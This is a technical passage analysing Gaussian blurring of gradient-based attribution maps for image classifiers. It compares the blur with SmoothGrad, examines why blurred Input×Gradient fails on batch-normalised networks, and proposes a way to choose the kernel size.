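Rao and colleagues tested the blur against SmoothGrad on VGG11 and ResNet18, with IG and IxG as the underlying methods. They blurred the maps with $K = 129$. For SmoothGrad, they averaged over 15 noisy copies, tried noise levels from 1% to 30%, and reported the best one. The blur localised significantly better than SmoothGrad in every combination except IxG on ResNet18. Its scores on DiFull dropped somewhat because blurring spreads attribution across cell borders.

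SmoothGrad was tested at its best noise level, but it could perhaps have done a little better with more copies, since Smilkov and colleagues saw improvement up to about 50. The noise example gives a rough idea of how much more copies could help. Even if the noise were independent from copy to copy, 15 copies would reduce it only 3.9-fold and raise the localisation score from 0.26 to 0.28. Matching the blur's 105-fold reduction would take about 11,000 copies.

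Besides averaging a different number of values, a blur removes speckle that stays the same in every noisy copy, which SmoothGrad leaves in place. But a blur removes speckle regardless of its cause, so it also removes fine detail that correctly describes the classifier.

A blur can make a map more stable, even though it works on a single image. In the two-pixel network $\mathrm{ReLU}(2a - b)$ with $a = 0.5$, raising $b$ from 0.99 to 1.01 changes the IxG map from (1, −0.99) to (0, 0). If a blur replaces both scores with their average, the map changes only from (0.005, 0.005) to (0, 0). The change is much smaller because the two scores add up to the output, which falls by only 0.01. In a large network, a blur has this effect only to the extent that its windows contain whole contributions. If a gradient changes so that a contribution moves to a distant part of the image, the blurred map changes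 too.

The blur also requires much less computation than SmoothGrad. S-IxG takes one backward pass, as IxG does, while SmoothGrad with 15 copies takes 15. If IG uses 50 points on its path, S-IntGrad needs 50 gradients and SmoothGrad with IG needs 750. The blur itself adds almost no computation because a two-dimensional Gaussian blur can be done along the rows and then along the columns. With $K = 129$, this takes 258 multiplications per pixel instead of 16,641. That is about 52 million for a grid, compared with tens of billions for one pass through a VGG network.

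The blur does require choosing a hyperparameter, $K$, although Rao and colleagues say in the later version of their study that, unlike SmoothGrad, it requires none. On VGG11, the correlation between S-IntGrad and Grad-CAM ranges from 0.42 to 0.80 depending on $K$. But trying another $K$ takes almost no time, because the same unblurred map can be reused, while every new noise level in SmoothGrad requires a new set of gradients.

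### Earlier uses of the blur

Blurring gradient maps for a localisation test predates S-IxG. In *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016), Zhang, Lin and colleagues introduced the Pointing Game, which counts a hit if a map's highest-scoring point lies on the object or within 15 pixels of it. Before the test, they blurred the maps from raw gradients, LRP and deconvolution, an older method that changes the backward pass at each ReLU. They report that blurring slightly improved the results, because these maps tend to be sparse and noisy at the pixel level.

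Their blur was much milder, with a standard deviation of 2% of the image's longer side. For a 224-pixel square photograph, that is about 4.5 pixels, which corresponds to a $K$ of about 18. By comparison, $K = 129$ on a 448-pixel grid gives a standard deviation of 7.2% of the width.

For raw gradients and deconvolution, Zhang and colleagues took the largest absolute value across the colour channels before blurring, so the blur could not cancel positive values against negative ones. They note that the gradient magnitude map for a class is identical to the map for the negative of that class, so blurring it can't separate evidence for a zebra from evidence against one. The blur can still help in the Pointing Game, which depends only on the location of the map's maximum, by moving that maximum from an isolated spike to the area where large gradients are densest. With the blur, raw gradients on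 VGG16 scored 76.0% on the VOC07 photographs, compared with 69.5% for always pointing at the centre of the image.

TorchRay, a library of attribution methods from Facebook Research, offers the same kind of blur as an option, off by default. The user sets the standard deviation as a fraction of the map's longer side. For the raw gradient, the library again takes the largest absolute value across channels before blurring. In Facebook Research's *Benchmarking*, the raw gradient scores 76.3% on the same VOC07 test with VGG16, very close to the result of Zhang and colleagues. But it's unclear from the benchmark whether this score includes a blur, so we can't tell from the match how much the blur contributed.

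TorchRay also contains a method called linear approximation, which multiplies each value by its gradient and sums the signed products over the channels. At the input layer this is IxG. The optional filter comes after that sum, so switching it on gives S-IxG, apart from how the software cuts off the Gaussian. The blur therefore existed before Rao and colleagues proposed it. They added much larger kernels for signed maps, the largest 57% as wide as the grid, and a test on grids that could measure the result.

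## Networks with batch normalisation, where blurring Input×Gradient fails

Blurring improves both IxG and IG on VGG networks, but only IG on ResNets. Rao and colleagues suspected batch normalisation, which ResNets have and their VGG networks lacked. They tested a VGG11 with batch normalisation layers, and later a VGG19 with them, and S-IxG showed no systematic improvement on either as the kernel grew. The most likely reason is that IxG leaves out a network's bias terms, but the evidence for this is incomplete.

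The rank correlations with Grad-CAM at the final layer show how differently the two methods respond to a blur on ResNets:

| Map and network | No blur | $K=9$ | $K=17$ | $K=33$ | $K=65$ | $K=129$ | $K=257$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-IxG, ResNet18 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| S-IxG, ResNet152 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| S-IntGrad, ResNet18 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
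| S-IntGrad, ResNet152 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.44 |

For S-IxG on ResNet18, the correlation never rises above 0.18, and at $K = 257$ it is lower than without any blur. Before blurring, IxG and IG are almost equally bad on this network, at 0.14 and 0.18, but at $K = 129$ IxG is at 0.13 and IG is at 0.63. Both maps look like noise pixel by pixel, but only IG's signed scores are informative when summed over a region.

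On a ResNet, Input×Gradient (IxG) at the final layer gives the same scores as Grad-CAM, apart from the negative scores that Grad-CAM discards. So IxG has the right scores at that layer, but blurring its pixel-level map can't recover them.

### A shift and a scale

During training, a batch normalisation layer subtracts each channel's average over the current batch of images and divides by its standard deviation. It then applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and a learned shift $\beta$. After training, the layer uses a fixed mean $\mu$ and variance $v$, which are running averages from the training batches. For an incoming value $z$, its output is

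$$y = \gamma\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sqrt{v+\epsilon}} + \beta = s\,z + (\beta - s\mu), \qquad s = \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{v+\epsilon}} ,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The trained layer therefore multiplies by $s$ and adds a constant. The gradient depends on $s$, but the constant drops out when we differentiate.

Merging this layer into the convolution before it doesn't change the network's output. IxG depends only on the function that the network computes, so the scores stay the same too. After merging, a VGG11 with batch normalisation is an ordinary VGG11 with different weights and biases, and blurring its IxG map still fails. The cause must therefore be the weights and biases that training with batch normalisation produces, rather than the layers themselves.

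### The proposed explanation

Rao and colleagues reason that centring a layer's inputs around zero makes their signs effectively random. Each input contributes its value times a weight to the next layer, so the sign of its contribution becomes random too. Whether the evidence counts for or against the class then depends on the biases of the normalisation layers, which IxG ignores.

The first half of this argument is doubtful for these networks. In both the ResNets and the VGG networks with batch normalisation, a ReLU comes between a normalised value and the next convolution, so the convolution receives no negative inputs. The pixel values have both signs, but they also do in the plain VGG networks, where blurring works. The second half, about the missing biases, is more plausible.

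### Two examples with one input

Suppose a layer subtracts an average of 0.5 and the next weight is −1, so that

$$f(x) = -(x - 0.5), \qquad x = 0.1 .$$

The output is +0.4 because the input is below average, and a lower input raises the output for this class. The gradient is −1, so IxG gives the input −0.1, and the bias accounts for the remaining +0.5. The IxG score therefore has the wrong sign as a measure of what this input contributes relative to an average one.

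Rao and colleagues describe this situation, but it can't explain why blurring works for IG. The function has the same slope everywhere, so IG from a zero baseline also gives −0.1, which is the correct change from $f(0) = 0.5$ to $f(0.1) = 0.4$. IG would give +0.4 only from a baseline of 0.5.

IG and IxG differ only if the gradient changes along the path. A ReLU can make this happen:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5), \qquad x = 0.8 .$$

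The output is 0.3. The slope at 0.8 is 1, so IxG gives 0.8 and leaves out a bias contribution of −0.5. On the path from 0 to 0.8, the ReLU is off until 0.5, so IG gives 0.3, the full output. If the threshold were 0.7, the output and the IG score would both fall to 0.1, but IxG would still give 0.8.

This example shows how IG can account for a bias that IxG misses. It doesn't show why a blur would fail, because there is only one input and its IxG score at least has the right sign. For that we need a second pixel in the same window:

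$$f(x,y) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.5) - \mathrm{ReLU}(y), \qquad x = 0.8,\; y = 0.5 .$$

The output is −0.2. The IxG scores are 0.8 and −0.5, and a blur that averages them gives +0.15. The IG scores are 0.3 and −0.5, which average to −0.1. Blurred IxG marks this window as evidence for the class, although the two pixels together lower the output.

A bias also makes the blurred map less stable. In the two-pixel network $\mathrm{ReLU}(2a-b)$, which has no bias, a blur almost removes the jump in the map. In $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.5)$, raising $x$ from 0.49 to 0.51 raises both the output and the IG score from 0 to only 0.01, but the IxG score jumps from 0 to 0.51. No other score in the map cancels this jump, because the −0.5 that would balance it comes from the bias.

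The problem grows with the size of the mean that the layer subtracts. If a unit's values cluster around 5 and the layer subtracts 5, a value of 5.3 passes through the ReLU as 0.3. Input×Gradient at that unit gives 5.3 because it leaves out the −5 from the subtraction. Centring also tends to put the ReLU's threshold in the middle of a unit's usual range, so small changes to an image can switch many such units on or off.

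### Biases as extra inputs

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, give an exact account of what IxG leaves out. Collect all the biases of a ReLU network in a list $b$ and treat them as inputs alongside the pixels $x$. Multiplying both by a positive number $k$ multiplies every value in the network by $k$, so $f(kx; kb) = k f(x;b)$. Differentiating with respect to $k$ and setting $k = 1$ gives

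$$f(x;b) = \sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} + \sum_j b_j\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial b_j} .$$

The first sum is the total of the IxG map, and the second is the contribution of the biases. In the two examples with one input, the formula gives $-0.1 + 0.5 = 0.4$ and $0.8 - 0.5 = 0.3$.

The list $b$ has to include the constants from batch normalisation, which Srinivas and Fleuret call implicit biases. They observed that these are often much larger than the ordinary biases, though they don't give figures. If this is true of the networks that Rao and colleagues used, it would explain why S-IxG works despite the ordinary biases of a VGG network but fails with the biases of a ResNet.

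The same formula holds for any activation inside the network, so it also tells us what a blur recovers. Let $r_p$ be the final-layer IxG score at position $p$, and $A_i^{(p)}$ the part of pixel $i$'s score that passes through that position. Without biases, these parts add up to $r_p$. With biases,

$$\sum_i A_i^{(p)} = r_p - d_p ,$$

where $d_p$ is the part of $r_p$ that comes from biases in the layers below. Averaging over more pixels can remove scatter, but it leaves $d_p$ in place. If $d_p$ is small or nearly the same everywhere, the blurred map still shows where $r_p$ is large. If it varies as much as $r_p$ does, the blurred map can be smooth and wrong.

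### FullGrad

A convolutional layer adds the same bias at every position, but the gradient differs from one position to the next. The bias contributions of each channel therefore form a map, and Srinivas and Fleuret combine these maps with IxG in a method called FullGrad:

$$S(x) = \psi\big(x \odot \nabla_x f\big) + \sum_{l}\sum_{c} \psi\big(b_{l,c}\,\nabla_{z_{l,c}} f\big) .$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies the two arrays element by element, $b_{l,c}$ is the bias of channel $c$ in layer $l$, and $z_{l,c}$ is that channel's array after the layer adds the bias. The function $\psi$ takes absolute values, rescales each map to lie between 0 and 1, and enlarges it to the size of the image. For one photograph run through VGG-16, no single layer's bias map outlined the object well, but the sum of all the layers' maps did.

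FullGrad would not show why S-IxG fails. The signed contributions add up to the logit, but $\psi$ removes their signs, so a bias of −0.5 can no longer offset an IxG score of 0.8. Rescaling also gives a map of tiny contributions the same range as a map of large ones. A better test would add the signed bias maps to the IxG map of a ResNet, blur the result and measure its localisation. If the missing biases are the cause, this should close most of the gap between S-IxG and S-IntGrad.

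*FullGrad+*, a variant in *LibraGrad* (2024), adds the IxG map of every layer to the bias maps. Each IxG map divides up the same output, so summing them counts the same evidence several times.

Whether to credit a bias also depends on what an explanation should contain. For $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ at $x = 2$, IG from zero gives the input a score of 1. The full-gradient decomposition gives the input a score of 0 and credits the entire output to the constant 1 at the front. Srinivas and Fleuret prefer this because it needs no baseline. But crediting a constant may not help someone who wants to know which pixels matter. *Attribution Mask* (2021) notes that IG and DeepLift handle biases through their baselines, and that good baselines are hard to find.

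IG's dependence on a path also has a drawback, because IG can rank the inputs differently at two points with the same slopes. Srinivas and Fleuret consider a function that equals $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both inputs are at most 1, and $3x_1 + x_2$ when both are greater than 1. It is zero everywhere else, so it jumps at the edges of these regions and no ReLU network computes it exactly. At (4, 4), IG from zero gives 10 and 6, but at (1.5, 1.5) it gives 2.5 and 3.5. The slopes are 3 and 1 at both points, so the order changes only because a larger share of the second path lies in the lower region. S-IntGrad may localise well on ResNets partly because it includes the network's response to darker images, which IxG does not describe.

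### IxG and IG in networks without biases

In a ReLU network without biases, IxG equals IG from a zero baseline because the gradient is constant along the path. S-IxG and S-IntGrad are therefore also identical, so blurring cannot help one without helping the other.

Hesse and colleagues checked the equality by training three ImageNet networks with and without biases. The difference column gives the mean absolute relative difference between IxG and a numerical approximation of IG.

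| Network | Difference with biases | Difference without | Top-5 accuracy with biases | Top-5 accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.0% | 1.2% | 79.21% | 78.54% |
| VGG16 | 97.8% | 0.4% | 90.44% | 90.25% |
| ResNet-50 | 93.8% | 0.0% | 92.56% | 91.12% |

The ResNet-50 is a variant that trains without batch normalisation, so ordinary biases are enough to make the two maps very different. This complicates the explanation for the failed blur. VGG16 shows the largest difference of the three, yet blurring IxG works on the closely related VGG11 and VGG19. A large difference between individual pixels evidently doesn't prevent the blur from working, perhaps because much of it averages out within a window. Whether the blur works depends on the difference between the window sums, which this experiment didn't measure.

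### What the VGG test establishes

Adding batch normalisation to a VGG is a useful test because the rest of the architecture stays the same. Besides batch normalisation, ResNets have shortcuts around their layers and a much simpler classifier at the end. The VGG networks with batch normalisation have neither, and S-IxG still fails on them, so neither feature is necessary for the failure.

The test doesn't show that biases are the mechanism, because the two versions of VGG11 were trained separately and have different weights throughout. Batch normalisation also affects how rough the gradient is. Balduzzi and colleagues found that in untrained plain networks, batch normalisation makes units switch on and off more often between inputs. This would hurt a method that uses a single gradient more than it would hurt a method that averages gradients along a path.

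These two explanations overlap. A rough gradient can make the scores in a complete window add up incorrectly only if the network has biases, as in the jump from 0 to 0.51. But complete windows are rare, because the receptive fields are large and a Gaussian gives less weight to pixels far from its centre. Roughness might therefore do some damage even without biases, and the VGG test can't separate the two effects.

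### A later test with deleted patches

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, provide more direct evidence, although they didn't blur any maps. They divide each image into 16 patches, set one patch at a time to zero, and record how far the logit falls. They sum the attribution scores in each patch and compute the rank correlation between these sums and the falls in the logit. The final score is this correlation averaged over the ImageNet validation images. To make missing patches familiar to the network, they first fine-tune it on images, half of which are missing one random patch.

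Summing signed scores over a patch is similar to blurring with a square window a quarter of the image wide. On an ordinary ResNet-50, which has batch normalisation, IxG scored 0.070, compared with 0.196 for IG and 0.236 for Grad-CAM. Taking absolute values before summing raised IxG to 0.103 but lowered IG to 0.111. The signs therefore help IG predict the effect of deleting a patch but make IxG's predictions worse. We would expect this if IxG's sums were missing large bias contributions.

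Hesse and colleagues then used a ResNet-50 without batch normalisation, and the score improved for every method they examined. Removing the remaining biases improved the score further for almost all of them. On VGG-16, both changes also helped almost every method. Removing the biases is the more informative test of the bias explanation, because neither network in that comparison has batch normalisation.

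However, if the gain came from removing what IxG leaves out, mainly IxG should have improved, and IG improved too. Without these components, a network's response to deleted patches may simply be easier for any map to describe. Hesse and colleagues leave open whether removing batch normalisation helps because it removes the biases or because it removes the normalisation itself. The changes also reduced accuracy. After fine-tuning, the ordinary ResNet-50 classified 76.92% of images correctly, against 75.14% without batch normalisation and 73.28% without any biases.

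## What a larger kernel costs in fidelity to the model

Even on the networks where blurring works, a larger kernel makes it harder to tell which pixels a score came from. The grid tests hardly detect this loss, because their results depend only on which 224-pixel cell the score falls in. A kernel that does well on them can still move score from a small mark that the network relies on to the object beside it.

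### The total stays, but its position changes

The weights of the blur add up to 1. Away from the edges of the image, each pixel's score is therefore redistributed in full, and the total stays the same:

$$\sum_p \tilde A(p) = \sum_p \sum_q w(q)\,A(p+q) = \sum_r A(r) \sum_q w(q) = \sum_r A(r) .$$

S-IntGrad therefore still satisfies completeness, apart from edge effects. In *Not All CAMs Are Complete*, Buono calls completeness the key to faithfulness and argues that methods that violate it, such as SmoothGrad-based variants, are provably suboptimal. But the blur shows that completeness isn't enough for faithfulness. With $K = 129$, a score of 1 on a single pixel spreads over a patch 129 pixels wide. The sum stays the same, but no pixel in the patch, including the original one, has more than about 1/5,950 of the original score.

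Near the edge of the image, part of the blur window extends past the pixels. Rao and colleagues don't state how their blur handles this. If the missing pixels are treated as zeros, some of the score is lost, and a uniform map drops to about a quarter of its value in the corners. Mirroring the map at its edges preserves the total exactly. The calculations below use mirrored edges except where zeros are mentioned.

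### Leakage into disconnected cells

The DiFull grid test measures this displacement by connecting only one cell of the grid to the logit being explained. Unblurred IxG and IG maps at the input assign no attribution to the other cells. Blurring spreads attribution near a border into those cells, even though they can't influence the logit. Rao and colleagues call the resulting drop in localization score on VGG19 slight.

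Its size is easy to work out for score spread evenly over one cell. Consider a single border and a single row of pixels, and let $w_1(q)$ be the blur's weights along that row. A pixel $j$ steps from the neighbouring cell sends across the border whatever the blur moves by $j$ pixels or more in that direction. Adding this up over all the pixels in the row gives

$$m = \sum_{q>0} q\,w_1(q) \approx 0.09\,K ,$$

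so the row loses $m/224$ of its score over that border. For $K = 129$, $m$ is 11.7 pixels and the loss is 5.2%. Each cell of a 2×2 grid has two such borders, and the share that leaks is

$$1 - \Big(1 - \frac{m}{224}\Big)^2 .$$

| $K$ | $m$ (pixels) | Leaked share, mirrored edges | Leaked share, zeros at the edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.8 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 17 | 1.5 | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 33 | 3.0 | 2.6% | 2.7% |
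| 65 | 5.9 | 5.2% | 5.3% |
| 129 | 11.7 | 10.1% | 10.7% |
| 257 | 23.2 | 19.7% | 21.8% |

About a tenth of the score leaks at $K = 129$ and about a fifth at $K = 257$. Zeros at the edges make the leaked share slightly larger because they reduce the total score by removing some from the cell's outer sides only. Real maps can leak more or less than this. Score on an animal in the middle of its cell hardly leaks, while a pixel at the border loses almost half its score to the neighbouring cell.

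Whether the leak is an error depends on how a person reads the map. A pixel's S-IxG score is the rate at which the logit falls as a soft shadow centred on that pixel deepens. A shadow centred just outside the connected cell reaches into it, so a nonzero score there is correct. But most people read attribution maps pixel by pixel, and under that reading the score is wrong, because the pixel itself has no influence on the logit.

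### Why the grids favour wide kernels

The leak is small because the cells are large. For a square region with other pixels on all four sides, the share of evenly spread score that stays inside depends only on the ratio of $K$ to the region's width:

| $K$ as a share of the region's width | Score that stays inside |
|---|---|
| ¼ | 91% |
| ½ | 83% |
| 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 41% |

At $K = 129$, an inner cell in a grid of 112-pixel cells would lose 37% of its score, and an object 50 pixels wide would lose 70%. The target in these experiments is 224 pixels wide, so the blur can average over thousands of pixels while most of the window stays in one cell.

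The loss of fidelity is even harder to see on GridPG, where all the cells are connected. On VGG networks, the blurred maps tend to have negative scores in the cells outside the target. Positive score that leaks into a negative region makes it less negative, but isn't counted in the localisation score as long as the result stays below zero. This may be why localisation on GridPG keeps improving up to $K = 257$, even though a fifth of an evenly spread score would cross the cell borders at that size.

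Neither grid test checks where the score falls within the correct cell, so a kernel could also move all the evidence from a gazelle's head to the grass under its feet without changing either result.

### A small mark beside the object

Suppose a network recognises gazelles by a photographer's mark, because the same photographer took most of the gazelle pictures in its training set. The gazelle fills a square 100 pixels wide. The mark is 10 pixels wide, sits 10 pixels to the side of the gazelle, halfway up, and has the entire positive score. A map should therefore show only the mark. The table gives the shares of the score on the mark and the gazelle after a blur, with the rest on the background.

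| $K$ | On the mark | On the gazelle |
|---|---|---|
| No blur | 100% | 0% |
| 9 | 71% | 0% |
| 17 | 48% | 0% |
| 33 | 21% | 2% |
| 65 | 6% | 17% |
| 129 | 2% | 29% |

At $K = 129$, the total score on the gazelle is about 17 times the total on the mark. A test that adds up the score in a box around the animal would rate this map higher than the unblurred one, although the network never used the animal.

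The blurred map still peaks on the mark, so a careful reader could find it. But the value at the near edge of the gazelle is about 90% of that peak, and a coloured overlay would show one broad patch over both. If the gazelle and the mark each contribute half the score, the peak moves to about 7 pixels from the centre of the mark, on a strip of grass that contributes nothing.

Such shortcuts are hard to find even without a blur. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* reports cases where a network had learned to use a patch in the training images and ordinary attribution maps failed to reveal this. A wide blur does the most damage when a model has learned to rely on a fixed local region of the image, which is the case where Rao and colleagues suggest DiFull could matter in practice.

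### Does the blur need a choice of hyperparameters?

The blur used by Rao and colleagues requires choosing a kernel size, a standard deviation and a way to treat the edges, although they claim it needs "no selection of hyperparameters". *SAM The Sensitivity of Attribution Methods to Hyperparameters* (Bansal, 2020) defines an attribution method as a function of the image, the model and a set of hyperparameters. It places methods that use the exact gradient among those that in principle have no hyperparameters. IxG is one of these methods, but smoothing it to produce S-IxG adds hyperparameters.

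The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that the best $K$ depends on what the map is for. On the VGG grids, localisation improves as $K$ grows, so a user who wanted only a high localisation score could use the largest kernel without tuning. But agreement with Grad-CAM on individual grids peaks at a smaller kernel, and in the example with the mark, every increase in $K$ makes the map worse.

The choice of layer is also a trade-off, and Rao and colleagues leave it to the user whether to prefer finer detail near the input or better localisation near the output. A map computed at the input still covers the whole network after a wide blur, but it loses most of the detail that was the other reason for computing it there.

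### Is the speckle an artefact?

How much fidelity is lost to a blur depends on whether the detail it removes was meaningful. The scattered scores might accurately reflect the model, or they might come from meaningless changes in its gradient. Kim and colleagues also list saturation, the flat logit that motivated IG, as an explanation of poor gradient maps. Saturation explains why scores are missing on the object, but not why they appear elsewhere. A blur can fill such a gap with scores from neighbouring pixels, but these don't measure what the saturated feature contributed.

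Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) make the strongest recent case for taking the speckle seriously, in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*. They ask whether the fine detail in the raw gradient is noise or comes from the structure of the network. They argue that ReLU networks have sharp transitions and sometimes rely on individual pixels, so a grainy map accurately represents a grainy function. As evidence for the reliance on individual pixels, they cite an attack that makes networks misclassify an image by changing one pixel.

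That attack is weaker support than it seems. It searches for the most damaging pixel and can change it by any amount, while a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes to each pixel. The attack shows that a single pixel can matter a great deal, but not that the bright specks in a gradient map are such pixels.

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as an artefact. Both sides can accept that the derivatives are correct, including the spikes from max-pooling, and that the speckle therefore accurately shows how the network responds to tiny changes. It may still reveal little about the changes people care about, such as removing an ear or a patch of grass. Calling the speckle noise makes sense for questions about regions, but it may be the information needed for questions about single pixels, such as how easily someone could attack the network.

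An experiment could narrow this down by changing single high-scoring pixels by visible amounts and checking whether the logit changes as the gradient predicts. The first-order test by Muzellec and colleagues was similar, but it can't settle the question unless we know how fine its changes to the image were.

### Expected frequency

Mehrpanah and colleagues measure how grainy a map is by its average spatial frequency. They compute the map's power at each frequency, average over directions and scale the result so that it adds up to 1. The expected frequency is then

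$$\mathrm{EF}(e_f(x)) = \int \omega\,S_{e_f(x)}(\omega)\,d\omega ,$$

where $e_f(x)$ is the map for image $x$ and $S$ is its scaled power. A map with half its power at 2 cycles per image and half at 10 would have an expected frequency of 6.

Before the transform, they replace every score with its rank in the map. This keeps a few huge values from dominating the result, but it also gives differences among near-zero background scores as much weight as differences on the object. They note that the ranks are sensitive to small variations in the gradient, so they average over 1,000 images.

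Their theorem tries to supply the missing link between sharp changes in the network's output across images and speckle within a single map. They claim that the two are proportional at high frequencies for images whose neighbouring pixels are similar. The proof replaces the network with a kernel method, whose output is a weighted sum of similarities between the image and the training images. Plotted along a row of pixels, the brightness of the image and of a training image form two curves. If the similarity function has a sharp peak, its derivative jumps where the curves cross, and that jump adds high frequencies to the map.

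The argument by Mehrpanah and colleagues has a gap, because it treats the similarity at each position as a function of the brightness at that position alone. The Laplace kernel they use as a stand-in for a ReLU network normally depends on the distance between two whole images. Its gradient is then a multiple of the difference between those images, which is smooth wherever both images are smooth. Mehrpanah and colleagues also acknowledge that their assumptions rule out sharp edges in the photograph. Their experiments are therefore better evidence than their theorem.

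For these, they trained small convolutional networks with three to five layers on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They replaced each ReLU with softplus,

$$\mathrm{SoftPlus}(z;\beta) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\big(1+e^{\beta z}\big) ,$$

which has a rounded corner and approaches a ReLU as $\beta$ grows. Training stopped once a network reached a set validation accuracy, 60% on Imagenette, so that the networks would be comparable. Over ten random starts for each dataset, the expected frequency of the raw gradient rose with $\beta$ on average. The sharp corner of the ReLU is therefore one cause of the speckle, at least in small networks.

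Without the accuracy limit, the trend was less clear, and the networks with rounder corners were less accurate. Adding batch normalisation greatly strengthened the high frequencies, which fits the suspicion that blurred IxG fails on networks with it partly because their gradients are rougher. Shortcuts around layers strengthened the high frequencies slightly, though Balduzzi and colleagues found that shortcuts make gradients less noisy. Depth made little difference. In transformers trained on Imagenette, the ReLU version had a lower expected frequency than the GELU version (0.239 against 0.248). The theory predicts the opposite, because GELU is the smoother function.

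### The explanation gap

To measure faithfulness, Mehrpanah and colleagues assume that a method which smooths a map really explains a different model, a surrogate $\tilde f$. The explanation gap is the squared difference between the gradients of the two models over the training data:

$$\mathcal G(f,\tilde f) = \int_{x\in\mathcal X} \big\|\nabla f(x) - \nabla\tilde f(x)\big\|_2^2\,dx .$$

The raw gradient has a gap of zero by definition. For most other methods nobody can write down $\tilde f$, so they use the change in expected frequency as a stand-in:

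$$\Delta\mathrm{EF} = \big|\mathrm{EF}(\nabla f) - \mathrm{EF}(e_f)\big| .$$

The table gives the published results, multiplied by 10,000, for four networks. Each entry is the expected frequency, followed by the gap in brackets. The first two columns are for small networks trained on Imagenette, one with ReLUs and one with softplus at $\beta = 0.9$.

| Method | ReLU | Softplus | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
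|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.390 (0) | 0.202 (0) | 0.263 (0) | 0.222 (0) |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 (0.104) | 0.196 (0.005) | 0.247 (0.017) | 0.221 (0.001) |
| IG | 0.396 (0.007) | 0.205 (0.003) | 0.253 (0.010) | 0.221 (0.001) |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.300 (0.090) | 0.202 (0.000) | 0.294 (0.031) | 0.222 (0.000) |
| DeepLift | 0.394 (0.005) | 0.204 (0.002) | 0.254 (0.009) | 0.224 (0.003) |
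| Grad-CAM | 0.293 (0.097) | 0.177 (0.025) | 0.133 (0.130) | 0.181 (0.041) |
| LRP | 0.394 (0.005) | undefined | 0.282 (0.019) | undefined |

On the ReLU network, SmoothGrad lowers the expected frequency by about a quarter and so has a large gap. The softplus network's raw gradient is already smoother than the ReLU network's smoothed gradient, and SmoothGrad changes it little. Mehrpanah and colleagues conclude that a network can have simple explanations without a loss of faithfulness. This is true of the softplus network, but its explanations don't help someone who has to explain the ReLU network. Grad-CAM has the largest gap on ResNet-50 and the ViT.

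The frequency gap is a poor measure of faithfulness, because two maps can have the same expected frequency and otherwise be completely different. IG multiplies by the pixel values and averages over a whole path, yet its gap on the ReLU network is only 0.007. Shifting a map doesn't change its expected frequency either, so a map shifted from the gazelle onto the grass would have a gap of zero. Mehrpanah and colleagues count this as an advantage, but it is a serious defect in a measure of faithfulness. They describe the gap as meaningful mainly for comparing methods, and informally as the amount of engineering that went into simplifying a map.

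### Does a blurred map describe a surrogate?

SmoothGrad has an exact surrogate, because its expected map is the gradient of the averaged model. Mehrpanah and colleagues also list spatial Gaussian blur as a way to create a surrogate, though none of the methods in their tables blurs the map. But when the blur is applied after the gradient, in general no surrogate exists.

The two-pixel network $f(a,b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(2a-b)$ shows why. Its gradient is (2, −1) where $b$ is less than $2a$, and (0, 0) where it is greater. A blur that averages the two pixels turns these into (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 0), which can't be the gradients of any continuous function. Such a function would rise by $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 2 = 1.5$ from (0, 0) to (1, 2) along a path just inside the region where the ReLU is on, but wouldn't change on the way back just outside that region. It would then have two different values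 at (0, 0). The original gradient doesn't have this problem, because the change along the first path is $2 \times 1 - 1 \times 2 = 0$.

Adding a blur layer to the front of the network would create a real surrogate, whose gradient has to be computed at the blurred image. S-IxG and S-IntGrad never blur the image, so they don't compute that gradient.

Each S-IxG score is a derivative of the original logit at the original image, so a blurred map describes the original model, whereas a SmoothGrad map describes a surrogate. The objection to smoothing still applies in a different form, because the blur changes the size of the disturbance whose effect each score measures. A blurred map is faithful when read as showing the effects of soft patches about as wide as the kernel, but unfaithful when read as showing the effects of individual pixels.

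The explanation gap doesn't show how much blur is too much. A program can compute the gap for a finished map directly, by comparing the map before and after the blur. If the scores are independent from pixel to pixel, the squared difference is 95% of the map's total squared score at $K = 9$ and over 99.9% at $K = 129$. By this measure the two kernels are almost equally unfaithful, but $K = 9$ leaves 71% of the score on a 10-pixel mark and $K = 129$ leaves 2%.

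### A proposal for choosing the kernel size

The following proposed procedure is based on the evidence so far, but no published experiment has tested it as a whole. All sizes are in image pixels.

1. Set an upper limit from what the map has to keep apart. A kernel half as wide as the object keeps 83% of an evenly spread score inside it. If something small beside the object might matter, the limit is lower. A window reaches $(K-1)/2$ pixels from its centre, so two things with $d$ pixels between them don't mix if $K$ is at most $2d+1$. For the gazelle alone the limit is about 50, and with the mark 10 pixels away it is 21.

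2. Set a lower limit from the resolution of the network's last layers. For a VGG network it lies between $K = 33$ and $K = 65$, where the blur removes first most and then nearly all of the 32-pixel pattern that the last pooling layer can leave. On the VGG grids, most of the gain in agreement with Grad-CAM had also arrived by $K = 65$, at half the leakage of $K = 129$.

3. If the lower limit is above the upper one, no single kernel will do. This is the case for the gazelle with the mark. It's then better to show maps with several kernels side by side, including a very small one, which requires no new gradients.

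4. For a map at a deeper layer, divide $K$ by the distance between positions. A kernel of about 48 pixels at the input corresponds to 3 positions at the final convolutional layer of a VGG network, where positions are 16 pixels apart.

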